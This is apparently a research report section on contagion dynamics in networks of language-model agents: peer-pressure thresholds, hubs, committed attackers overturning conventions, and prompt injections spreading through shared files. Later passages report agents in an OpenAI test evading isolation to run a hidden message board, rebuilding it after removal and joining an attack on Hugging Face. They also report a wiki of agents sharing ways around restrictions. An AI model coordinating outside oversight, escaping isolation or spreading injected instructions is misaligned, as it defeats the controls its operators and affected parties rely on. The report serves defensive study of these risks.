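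The infection models in the last two sections assume simple contagion, in which one exposure can be enough. In a complex contagion, an agent adopts a claim only with support from several neighbours. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy stress that complex contagion depends on the number of different sources rather than the number of exposures. Someone may need many contacts to catch a disease, but these can all be with the same person, whereas a strange rumour may stay unbelievable until a second person confirms it.

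### A shortcut that speeds up only simple contagion

Suppose 15 agents form a ring, and each exchanges messages with the two nearest agents on each side. Agents 1 and 2 start out believing a false claim and never drop it. We add one link across the ring, from agent 1 to agent 9.

| Believing neighbours needed | Steps to reach everyone, original ring | With the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 2 |
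| Two | 6 | 6 |

When one believing neighbour is enough to persuade an agent, the claim advances two places in each direction per step. Agent 9 adopts the claim immediately through the shortcut, and the claim then spreads from both sides of the ring at once.

When an agent needs two neighbours to believe the claim before adopting it, the claim advances only one place in each direction per step. Agent 9 hears it from agent 1 straight away, but nobody near agent 9 confirms it until step 5. Agent 9 therefore adopts the claim at step 6, the same step as without the shortcut.

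A wider bridge would let the claim cross. If agents 1 and 2 both write to agent 9, it adopts the claim at step 1. A third link, from agent 1 to agent 10, gives agent 10 two believing neighbours at step 2, and the claim then reaches everyone in four steps. The example follows one of Centola and Macy's diagrams, but the timings are new calculations. Centola and Macy show that on a ring like this, a bridge needs three links if agents need two sources, six if they need three sources, and ten if they need four.

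Centola and Macy also simulated 40,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours, and replaced some local links with random ones. Simple contagion sped up as the share of random links grew. When people needed two adopting neighbours, a moderate number of random links helped, but the spread collapsed once about 10% of links were random. When they needed three, it collapsed at about 3%. This happened because replacing local links gradually broke up the groups that provided reinforcement.

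Later work suggests that this advantage of clustering is fairly narrow. In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024), people had a low chance of adopting a behaviour until a set number of their neighbours had adopted it, and a higher chance after that. Even under the most favourable conditions, clustered networks beat random ones by a 5% margin in only 22% of the combinations of the two chances. Clustering helped when adoption was almost impossible without reinforcement and almost certain with it. Otherwise, reaching new people usually worked better than reinforcing the message among the same ones.

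*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) also found that long links speed up the spread when adoption is partly random. In the 15-agent ring, if an agent with one believing neighbour had a 10% chance of adopting the claim at each step, agent 9 would have a 34% chance of adopting it through the shortcut within four steps. Centola and Macy had also tested random adoption and found that long links hindered the spread, but in their version people could also abandon the behaviour.

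Wan and colleagues found that clustering helps spread even less when adopters stay influential for longer. Random links may therefore be riskier than clustered ones where agents share a memory or keep long message histories.

### Why a hub can resist

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), each agent adopts a new state once a set fraction of its neighbours have adopted it. With a threshold of 18%, an agent with five neighbours needs to hear from only one, since one is 20% of five. An agent with six neighbours needs two, and a hub with 100 needs 18.

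A single starting agent can therefore set off a large cascade only if enough of the agents with five or fewer links connect to one another. On ordinary random networks with this threshold, that happens when the average agent has between about one and six links. With fewer links, the network breaks into separate pieces, and with more, most agents have too many neighbours for a single persuaded one to sway them.

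Near the upper limit, large cascades are very rare but reach almost every agent. In 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 agents, Watts saw one cascade spread through nearly the whole network, while the others stayed small. A safety test with a few hundred runs would probably have missed it.

Hubs made these networks more stable when the starting agent was chosen at random, the opposite of their effect on epidemics. The agents that are easiest to persuade have few links, so they pass the claim to few others. But a large cascade was much more likely if the starting agent was a hub. Near the limits of the range, its probability was roughly proportional to the starting agent's number of links.

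The hub's resistance depends on neighbours who don't believe the claim counting against it. If hearing the claim from any two neighbours is enough to persuade an agent, a hub with 100 neighbours is easier to persuade than an agent with four, because it has more chances to hear from two believers.

The choice of rule also changes what a compromised hub can do. In a star, the hub is the outer agents' only neighbour, so it converts all of them at once if they need a fraction of their neighbours to agree, but none of them if they need two separate sources. The experiments by Abedini and colleagues, in which a lying hub overturned most of the other agents' correct answers, fit the fractional rule much better, although their averaging model has no threshold.

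### How many peers does a language model need?

Researchers usually test this by telling a model how many peers hold a view and then asking for its own. Many of these experiments build on Solomon Asch's work in the 1950s, in which people compared the lengths of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), Asch's participants went along with the unanimous group on about 32% of the trials in which it gave a wrong answer.

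Some models respond as complex contagion would predict. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash yes-or-no questions about green energy, vaccination and responsible AI. Each prompt told the model what it had supposedly answered before and what share of its ten peers disagreed, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The model's chance of switching followed an S-shaped curve, staying low at first, then rising steeply and levelling off. Gemini needed more than 70% of its peers to disagree before it switched, while GPT-4o-mini switched when only a minority did.

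*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) found the same shape with two small open models. Each agent read a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston and learned how many of ten peers had accepted it. With Mistral-7B, the chance of acceptance reached 50% when about two peers had accepted a plausible temperature, five a borderline one and ten an implausible one. The peers' reliability also mattered. To accept a plausible forecast, Qwen2.5-3B needed three expert peers but more than nine unreliable ones.

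The prompts partly built in this threshold by stating that the agent tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do. When the prompt instead described the agent as credulous, Qwen accepted even implausible forecasts after hearing from one peer, and when it described the agent as sceptical, Qwen never accepted them. A developer's system prompt can therefore determine whether a claim spreads by simple contagion, by complex contagion or not at all.

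Banerjee and Moghaddas then put 30 of these agents on networks with the same number of links but different amounts of clustering. With Qwen, the forecast reached an average of 67% of agents on clustered networks and 43% on nearly random ones. With Mistral, the averages were 83% and 65%. They chose forecasts close to the point where spread becomes possible, so clustering probably matters less for claims that are much easier or harder to believe.

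In another test, the researchers gradually added attackers, agents that never gave up the forecast, until every agent believed it. When they gradually removed the attackers, the other agents kept believing it.

Newer models often need less reinforcement. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6-sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled in a missing word in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence, to show which words it favoured. It then had to choose between its favourite and another word, and was told that one, two, five or ten other participants had all chosen the other word.

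When the model had sometimes produced the other word on its own, one participant raised that word's share of answers by an average of 22 percentage points, and ten participants raised it by 49. The effect barely changed between five and ten participants. Since one participant had an effect, not every model needed to hear from at least two. Individual models or sentences could still have sharper thresholds that the average hides.

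A word's meaning mattered more than the number of participants. For words the models had never produced themselves, ten participants raised their share by 30 points if the meaning was close to that of the favourite word, and by 24 if it was moderately close. If the meaning was very different, the average shift was zero. The shift also varied by model. With ten participants and a word the model had sometimes produced, it ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

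Dissent can matter as much as the number of agreeing peers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) placed a model among six other agents and varied how many gave the same answer. Llama3-70B conformed 32.6% of the time when three agreed and 69.9% when all six did. The rate rose sharply between five and six, the step that removed the only dissenter. Losing the last dissenter might also explain the jump that Chataigner and colleagues saw when they replaced all four answers reaching a star's centre. But Qwen2-72B, in a different version of the test, conformed more often with one dissenter (39.9%) than with none (30.0%).

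*The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025) compared models with people in two choice experiments and found that the models adopted something after a smaller share of others had done so. The constant conversion rate that Niu and colleagues measured can't show whether repeated reports reinforce each other, because each neighbour had read only one false report.

The evidence suggests that a plausible claim often spreads among language models by something close to simple contagion. A less plausible claim may need repeating by several peers, and some claims fail to persuade however many peers repeat them. An injected prompt that an agent obeys without being persuaded also spreads by simple contagion.

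Requiring an agent to hear from several neighbours protects it only if those neighbours are real. In most of these experiments, the peers were only lines of text in a prompt. An attacker that can write to an agent may be able to invent several peers in the same way, unless the software verifies who sent each message.

### Overturning a convention among 10,000 agents

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement on a much larger scale using the naming game. In each interaction, two linked agents each choose one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five interactions. The agents are not rewarded for agreement across the whole population, but one word usually takes over.

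Because calling a live model for every choice would have been too expensive, the researchers used policies that Flint and colleagues had extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. A policy is a table that gives the probability of choosing each word for each of the 1,365 possible memories. In earlier tests, these tables closely reproduced the behaviour of populations of live models. The words came in eleven pairs, such as she/he and tall/short.

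The simulations used between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on four topologies: a complete graph, which gives a well-mixed population; a random regular network, in which every agent has four links; and two networks with power-law degree distributions and a minimum of four links per agent. With an exponent of 2.5 and 10,000 agents, agents averaged 8.6 links and the largest hubs had up to 100. With an exponent of 5, the average was 4.8 links and large hubs were rare.

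To test how easily an attacker could overturn a convention, the researchers started 10,000 agents in agreement on one word and then committed some of them to the other. The critical fraction is the smallest share of committed agents that changed the population's word in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives medians over all models, all word pairs and both directions. The shares of link ends are new estimates from the degree distributions.

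| Committed agents' position | Exponent 2.5: share of agents | Share of link ends | Exponent 5: share of agents | Share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 16% | 6.4% | 13% |
| Random | 16.0% | 16% | 12.8% | 13% |
| Low-degree agents | 34.9% | 17% | 15.4% | 13% |

On the network with large hubs, an attacker needed about 260 agents in the best positions, 1,600 in random ones or 3,490 in the worst. Attacking from hubs never took more agents than attacking from random positions, which never took more than attacking from low-degree ones. The mean for hubs was 9.0%, because some conventions were much harder to overturn than the median.

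The share of link ends may matter because it determines how often agents talk. In the main simulations, each interaction takes place on a randomly chosen link, so an agent with ten times as many links talks ten times as often. If the attack simulations used the same rule, the committed agents needed about the same share of all conversations wherever they were in the network. This match holds on both networks, but it is only approximate because the medians combine very different models and words. Limiting how often a hub can speak should therefore make it less useful to an attacker.

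Hubs also need more conversations than low-degree agents to settle on a convention. As the population first formed one, hubs typically reached a given rate of successful matches only slightly before low-degree agents, though they had held about 8.4 times as many conversations by then. An honest hub is therefore hard to sway with a few messages, but a committed hub influences a large share of other agents' conversations.

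### Why quick agreement doesn't mean a robust convention

For GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4, the complete graph reached consensus fastest and the regular network slowest. With one word pair, QwQ took 12 times as long on the regular network. For most models, the complete graph was also the hardest to overturn. The table shows the median critical fraction when the committed agents were placed at random. The "preferred" word is the one agents usually agree on in a complete graph.

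| Model | Established word | Regular | Exponent 5 | Exponent 2.5 | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Preferred | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | Other | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | Preferred | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Other | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ | Preferred | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ | Other | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
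| Llama | Preferred | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama | Other | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The critical fraction was higher on the complete graph than on the regular network in five of the eight rows. For comparison, *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) gives a critical fraction of about 10% for the classical naming game, in which agents follow a simple fixed rule. The choice of model and word can matter more than the topology.

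Fixed neighbours must cause the gap between the regular network and the complete graph. If the simulation reshuffled all the links before every interaction, an agent with four links would meet random members of the population, as agents do on a complete graph, and the two networks would behave identically.

The most likely mechanism is that committed agents happen to surround some of the others. Suppose 13% of agents are committed. On a complete graph, every agent has about 13% of its conversations with them. On the regular network, about one agent in twelve has at least two committed neighbours out of four, so at least half of its conversations are with committed agents. Agents in this position probably switch first and then help convert their other neighbours. Agents remember which words they heard but not who used them, so one neighbour repeating a word can provide all the reinforcement,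 which would not count as a complex contagion by Centola and Macy's definition.

Part of the delay in reaching consensus also comes from keeping neighbours fixed, because different parts of the network can settle on different words. Passaro and colleagues tested this by reshuffling the links before every interaction while keeping each agent's number of links the same. Consensus came faster in 31 of 42 combinations of model and word pair and slower in three, with a median time reduction of 14%. They did not repeat the attack simulations with reshuffled links, so the explanation for why sparse networks are easier to overturn is still untested.

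Llama was the main exception. Its preferred words were easiest to overturn on the complete graph and hardest on the regular network. For its other words, topology had no significant effect, and in six of nine word pairs, 1 to 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn them. In a few more cases, the starting convention collapsed without any committed agents. The complete graph also wasn't always the fastest for Llama, and for three word pairs the usual order of speeds was reversed.

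Fixed neighbours can also make agreement possible. Groups of at least 1,000 Llama agents never settled on "young" or "old" in a complete graph, but they always reached agreement in the regular network and in the network with an exponent of 5. Reshuffling the links eliminated this effect. For GPT-4o, the topology could change which word won. With 100,000 agents, "she" won every run in the complete graph and "he" won every run in the regular network. Such reversals occurred in only two of 42 combinations.

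The exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, the attack simulations used only one population size, and the agents could use only two words and had short memories. They could not argue, check facts or recognise an attacker. Neither word was false, so honest agents had no evidence to support the established convention. Agents that can check a disputed claim might resist a larger committed minority, and persuasive attackers might succeed with a smaller one.

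## Do real networks of AI agents have hubs, and does malicious content spread through them?

Many real networks of AI agents have hubs. Developers often give a small team an orchestrator, and hubs form in large open populations as the agents interact. There is less evidence on whether malicious content spreads through these hubs. In simulations, it spreads mainly through a few widely read agents and files. Outside the laboratory, researchers have counted planted instructions and seen agents copy one another's habits, but the available records don't show the path of a malicious message from one agent to the next.

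### Designed teams and open populations

In a designed team, anyone can find the hub by reading the code. The six frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested had three or four agents each, and two of the frameworks had a central manager. Teams this small have too few agents for a meaningful degree distribution, and their links usually change only when a developer changes them.

In an open population of AI agents, links form as agents choose what to read and whom to answer, so researchers have to reconstruct the network from activity records. Most of the data come from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum launched on 28 January 2026, where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch.

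*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna et al., 2026) used posts and comments from the first twelve days. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) used a snapshot from 4 February that also included replies to comments. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) mapped which agents replied to which. In all three networks, a link runs from the commenting or replying agent to the agent it answered.

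| | Price and colleagues | Li and colleagues | *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the network | 14,067 | 22,021 | 5,981 |
| What counts as a link | Comments on posts | Comments and replies | Replies |
| Average links per agent, in and out | About 15 | 19.0 | 23.4 |
| Links with a matching link back | 1.0% | 12.9% | 19.7% |

The number of links per agent varies widely around the average. In the network that Li and colleagues built, the median agent had 5 links and the most connected had 16,879. In Price and colleagues' network, one account had commented on posts by 3,473 others, about a quarter of the network.

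These accounts are not necessarily autonomous agents. Early checks on who ran an account were weak or absent, and Li and colleagues warn that people may have written or steered part of the activity. Only a small minority of accounts were active. Moltbook reported 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, but Price and colleagues found only 15,083 accounts that had posted or commented by 8 February.

### Do the hubs write or are they read?

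The accounts that comment most actively on others' posts are mostly different from those whose own posts attract active commenters. Price and colleagues ranked accounts on each of these, and no account appeared in the top 20 of both lists. The second most influential account by their main measure had received comments from 288 agents but had commented on posts by only 12.

Agents vary more in how many others they comment on than in how many comment on them. The most active commenter commented on 3,473 other accounts, while the most commented-on account received comments from 423. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, the median agent received replies from six others but replied to one. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) also found a longer tail for outgoing links than for incoming ones, although the top 10% of agents still received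 nearly half of all incoming interactions.

An account called eudaemon_0 is the main exception. It was the most commented-on account in the data from Price and colleagues, with 423 commenters, and it had commented on posts by 401 other accounts. An account like this would probably be the most useful for an attacker to compromise, because it takes in text from many agents and passes text to many.

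An infection on Moltbook can return to where it started, even though reciprocity is low. An agent normally has to read a post before commenting on it, so text has already passed from the author to the commenter, and the comment can then carry text back. The return is less certain, because many authors may never have seen the comments on their posts. Some 46% of accounts posted or commented exactly once, and the median account was active for only about two and a half minutes.

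Reciprocity also differs between the studies partly because they could count different interactions. Moltbook's public interface gave Price and colleagues only comments made directly on posts, and no more than 100 per post. Their network therefore omits any reply a post's author made to a commenter further down the thread.

The hubs may not last. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) covered 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments and found no accounts that stayed dominant from one day's network to the next. A defender who protected last week's hubs could therefore protect the wrong accounts.

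Nearly all these data come from the first two weeks. A later paper, *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026), reports an average of 4.2 connections per agent and an average distance between agents of 3.4 links, compared with 2.4 links in the February snapshot. But the network's density suggests that the sample contained only a few hundred agents, so the difference is weak evidence that Moltbook had changed.

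### How to test for a power law

A power law appears as a straight line when both axes of the degree distribution are logarithmic. Many other distributions look nearly straight over part of their range, so a plot is weak evidence. The usual test has four steps:

1. Choose a minimum degree above which the power law is supposed to hold.
2. Estimate the exponent from the *n* nodes above that minimum, using 1 + *n*/Σ ln(degree/minimum). For four nodes with degrees 10, 20, 40 and 80 and a minimum of 10, this gives 1.96.
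3. Measure the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve, then generate many artificial datasets from the curve. If fewer than 10% of them have a gap that large, reject the power law.
4. Check whether another distribution fits better. The main rival is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve.

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied tests of this kind to nearly 1,000 networks from biology, technology, transport and social life. Only 4% met their strictest standard for a scale-free network. For most of the networks, a log-normal distribution fit as well as or better than a power law. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free.

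Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2019) replied in *Scale-free networks well done* that the test is too strict because it requires a pure power law above the minimum degree, while real data contain noise and other distortions. Their method allows the power law to be multiplied by any factor that changes slowly enough, such as a logarithm, and estimates the exponent from the largest degrees. By this standard, scale-free networks are not rare.

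The two sides are largely answering different questions. Broido and Clauset ask whether a simple formula describes the data we have, while Voitalov and colleagues ask how the tail of the degree distribution would behave if degrees could grow without limit. Data from a finite network can't settle that second question. The first is more practical for an engineer with a system of fixed size, but neither answer determines how easily an infection spreads.

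On logarithmic axes, the distribution of comments per account in Price and colleagues' Moltbook data bends at around 580 comments, with a slope of about −0.7 below that point and −1.2 above it. A single power law would have one slope throughout. The limit of 100 comments per post may have caused some of the bend, because it hides part of the activity on the most popular posts. Price and colleagues did not fit exponents to the data.

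### Why a heavy tail matters anyway

The degree-based formula for the epidemic threshold is ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩. A few very large degrees can dominate the second moment, ⟨k²⟩, whatever distribution the other degrees follow. This report uses the Moltbook figures from Li and colleagues as an example, with its own calculations, which treat every link as two-way.

If every agent had the average of 19 links, the threshold would be 1/19, or about 0.053. If the degrees instead follow a log-normal distribution with the observed mean of 19.03 and median of 5, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ equals the mean multiplied by (mean/median)², or about 276. The threshold then falls to 0.0036, nearly 15 times lower, even though the distribution is not a power law.

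The largest account has an even greater effect in this formula, where its 16,879 links alone would raise ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ to at least 680. That overstates its importance, because well-connected agents on Moltbook mostly link to poorly connected ones, as in a star. The star calculation is therefore safer. It gives a spectral radius of about √16,879 ≈ 130 and a threshold of around 0.008, which is still only about a seventh of the value for equal degrees.

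These numbers illustrate the effect of a heavy tail and do not estimate the risk on Moltbook. The models assume that neighbours stay in contact, but the 448,238 interactions in this network average only about two per link. Hubs needn't be enormous to matter, since those that made attacks so much easier in the simulations by Passaro and colleagues had at most 100 links.

According to *Mind Viruses* (2026), an idea spreads exponentially among agents if each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is its chance of converting each one. At *p* = 0.1, that means more than ten contacts. The median Moltbook agent has too few contacts, but the average is above ten, so any spread would depend on the well-connected minority. The idea also has to survive between sessions. The agents in *Mind Viruses* lost their working context after each session, so they stayed infected only if they had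 saved the idea in their own files.

### Spread through files that people share

Personal assistants can form a network without contacting one another. For example, text passes between two assistants when one writes a report and a colleague's assistant reads it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated an office of 30 people, each with a private assistant that acted only when its user asked. The researchers planted malicious instructions in three files and tracked them for up to 60 time steps. They ran three simulations with each of four models.

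The table also includes results from smaller simulations with 3 to 12 assistants, which measured how often an assistant adopted the malicious goal after reading a file that contained it. The early reproduction number covers assistants infected in the first 15 steps.

| Model | Assistants infected, of 30 | Adoption after reading an infected file | Early reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 69% | 1.32 |
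| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 76% | 2.12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 94% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 100% | 1.59 |

The number of infected assistants grew roughly in a straight line, by about one every two steps, although we might expect exponential growth at first with reproduction numbers above 1. Growth was limited by how often assistants came across an infected file. In the smaller simulations, a file read by a clean assistant was infected only 18% to 55% of the time, depending on the model. The larger simulations had about 190 tasks in 60 steps, or roughly three per step, so each step offered few chances for a new infection.

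A few assistants caused most of the spread. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected nobody else, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. The top three infected 19, 16 and 12 others directly, and each was the most widely read assistant in its run. This concentration varied by model. No GPT-5.6 Luna assistant infected more than three others, and Kimi-K2.6's reproduction number is high in large part because of the one assistant that infected 19.

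Having many readers did not make an active assistant easier to infect. Among assistants that had at least five turns, 93% of those with many readers became infected, compared with 92% of those with few. Those with many readers were infected earlier, mainly because their users gave them work earlier and more often.

In the smaller simulations, standard network measures such as density, average degree and clustering barely correlated with how many assistants became infected (all correlations were between −0.05 and +0.07, pooled over the four models). But the researchers built all of these networks so that the first file could eventually reach everyone, so we can't infer from this result what would happen in a network with real gaps or extreme hubs.

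The infection rates are also probably higher than they would have been without the attacker's outside server, which restored the malicious text whenever an assistant lost part of it. This would not work if the assistants could contact only approved addresses.

### When a file is the hub

A single file can act as a hub. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a file written at step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Those 14 and the assistants they went on to infect made up 22 of the 30 infections.

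In the large simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each assistant had between three and nine sharing partners, yet one infected 19 others, apparently because its files had travelled beyond its usual partners. Counting each file's readers would have revealed this hub, but mapping who works with whom would not.

A file also can't recover by itself. In another DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, an assistant read one of the three original files and resisted it, but the file stayed in circulation and infected three other assistants. Those three and the assistants downstream of them accounted for 25 of the run's 28 infections.

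In the infection models, cleaning the assistants is not enough if they keep reading an infected file. Suppose an assistant rereads the file every ten days on average and always adopts its contents, and the operator wipes infected assistants after an average of ten days. Each assistant will then be infected half the time, even if the assistants never infect one another. Wiping them twice as fast lowers the share to a third. There is no threshold below which the infection dies out, because the file stays infected. Deleting or cleaning the file removes the source.

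The direction of the links matters for a shared file or shared memory, as it does for an agent that acts as a hub. Infected agents can reach the others through the file or memory only if they can write to it as well as read it.

Some shared channels don't appear in any design. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined 14 published set-ups for running agents on tests, where each run is supposed to be separate. In one, the default settings put the agents' separate software containers on the same internal network. The researchers started a small service in one container and read its contents from another. The same kind of attempt failed in a second set-up, which gave each run its own network. An operator's diagram of the first set-up would show no links between runs, although every run on the same machine could potentially reach every other.

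### How 1,200 agents used one message board

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains the most detailed record of a large group of agents communicating. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research studied an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, and each agent was meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and many of these later took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

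The main board began when an agent with an impossible task asked whether anyone had an idea. The message was not an injected prompt. Other agents started to answer, and 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours.

METR counted about 63,000 messages and 5,200 files by 13 July. Any agent that found the board could read all of it, so in principle the network was a complete graph with the board as its hub. But the board soon held too much to read, since the top-level list of messages alone came to 14 megabytes. Agents began to address one another by name, in about 25,000 messages, and to create personal mailboxes, which about 19,500 messages used.

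Some agents also became coordinators. One sent about 20% of all assignments at first and 10% on average while it was active. Other agents passed its assignments on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that came from it. Its share later fell to about 5% as other coordinators became busier. Removing this agent would therefore probably have slowed the group without stopping it.

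Removing a board did not end the communication for long either. OpenAI wiped an earlier board on 6 July when it replaced the software store. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next afternoon newly launched agents were again leaving messages in the store.

The mailboxes show how hard it is to recognise contagion. An agent created the first one on the evening of 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created a mailbox for the same reason, apparently without having seen the first. The first clear case of an agent copying the idea from another agent's mailbox came several hours after that. METR could distinguish copying from independent invention because it had the agents' recorded reasoning. Someone who saw only the board would probably have concluded that the habit spread from the first mailbox.

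These counts are approximate because the investigators used AI agents to sort and read most of the material, and those agents made mistakes that took some time to notice.

### What has anyone seen outside the laboratory?

Field data show that malicious content has reached places where agents could read it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a risk assessment by Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam that found 506 Moltbook posts with injected prompts within 72 hours. This figure counts possible exposures and doesn't show how many agents obeyed the prompts or passed them on.

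The same paper cites an OpenAI report of injected prompts that could copy themselves into emails, files and chat messages. These prompts emerged while OpenAI was training its models against attacks, and the company saw no effects outside simulated tools, so this is not a case of spread among deployed agents.

Wu and colleagues describe a third case, a wiki whose reconstructed edit history contains about 18,000 posts from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents shared answers and ways around restrictions. How they all came to use the same wiki is unknown. One agent may have told another, or they may have found it independently or received the same hint in their tasks.

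Wu and colleagues then tested whether agents would adopt unsafe behaviour they had not started. Agents took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% when they took over unfinished work that was already unsafe. The researchers wrote the unsafe work into the agents' history themselves, and state that they did not demonstrate an outbreak that spread on its own.

Researchers can't measure contagion on Moltbook from its public data, which show who commented on a post but not who read it without commenting, and give vote totals without the voters' names. Even the totals are hard to interpret, because one post received 886,840 upvotes, nearly 59 times the number of accounts that Price and colleagues saw post or comment. Researchers would need records of what each agent read and what it did afterwards, much like the ones OpenAI gave METR.
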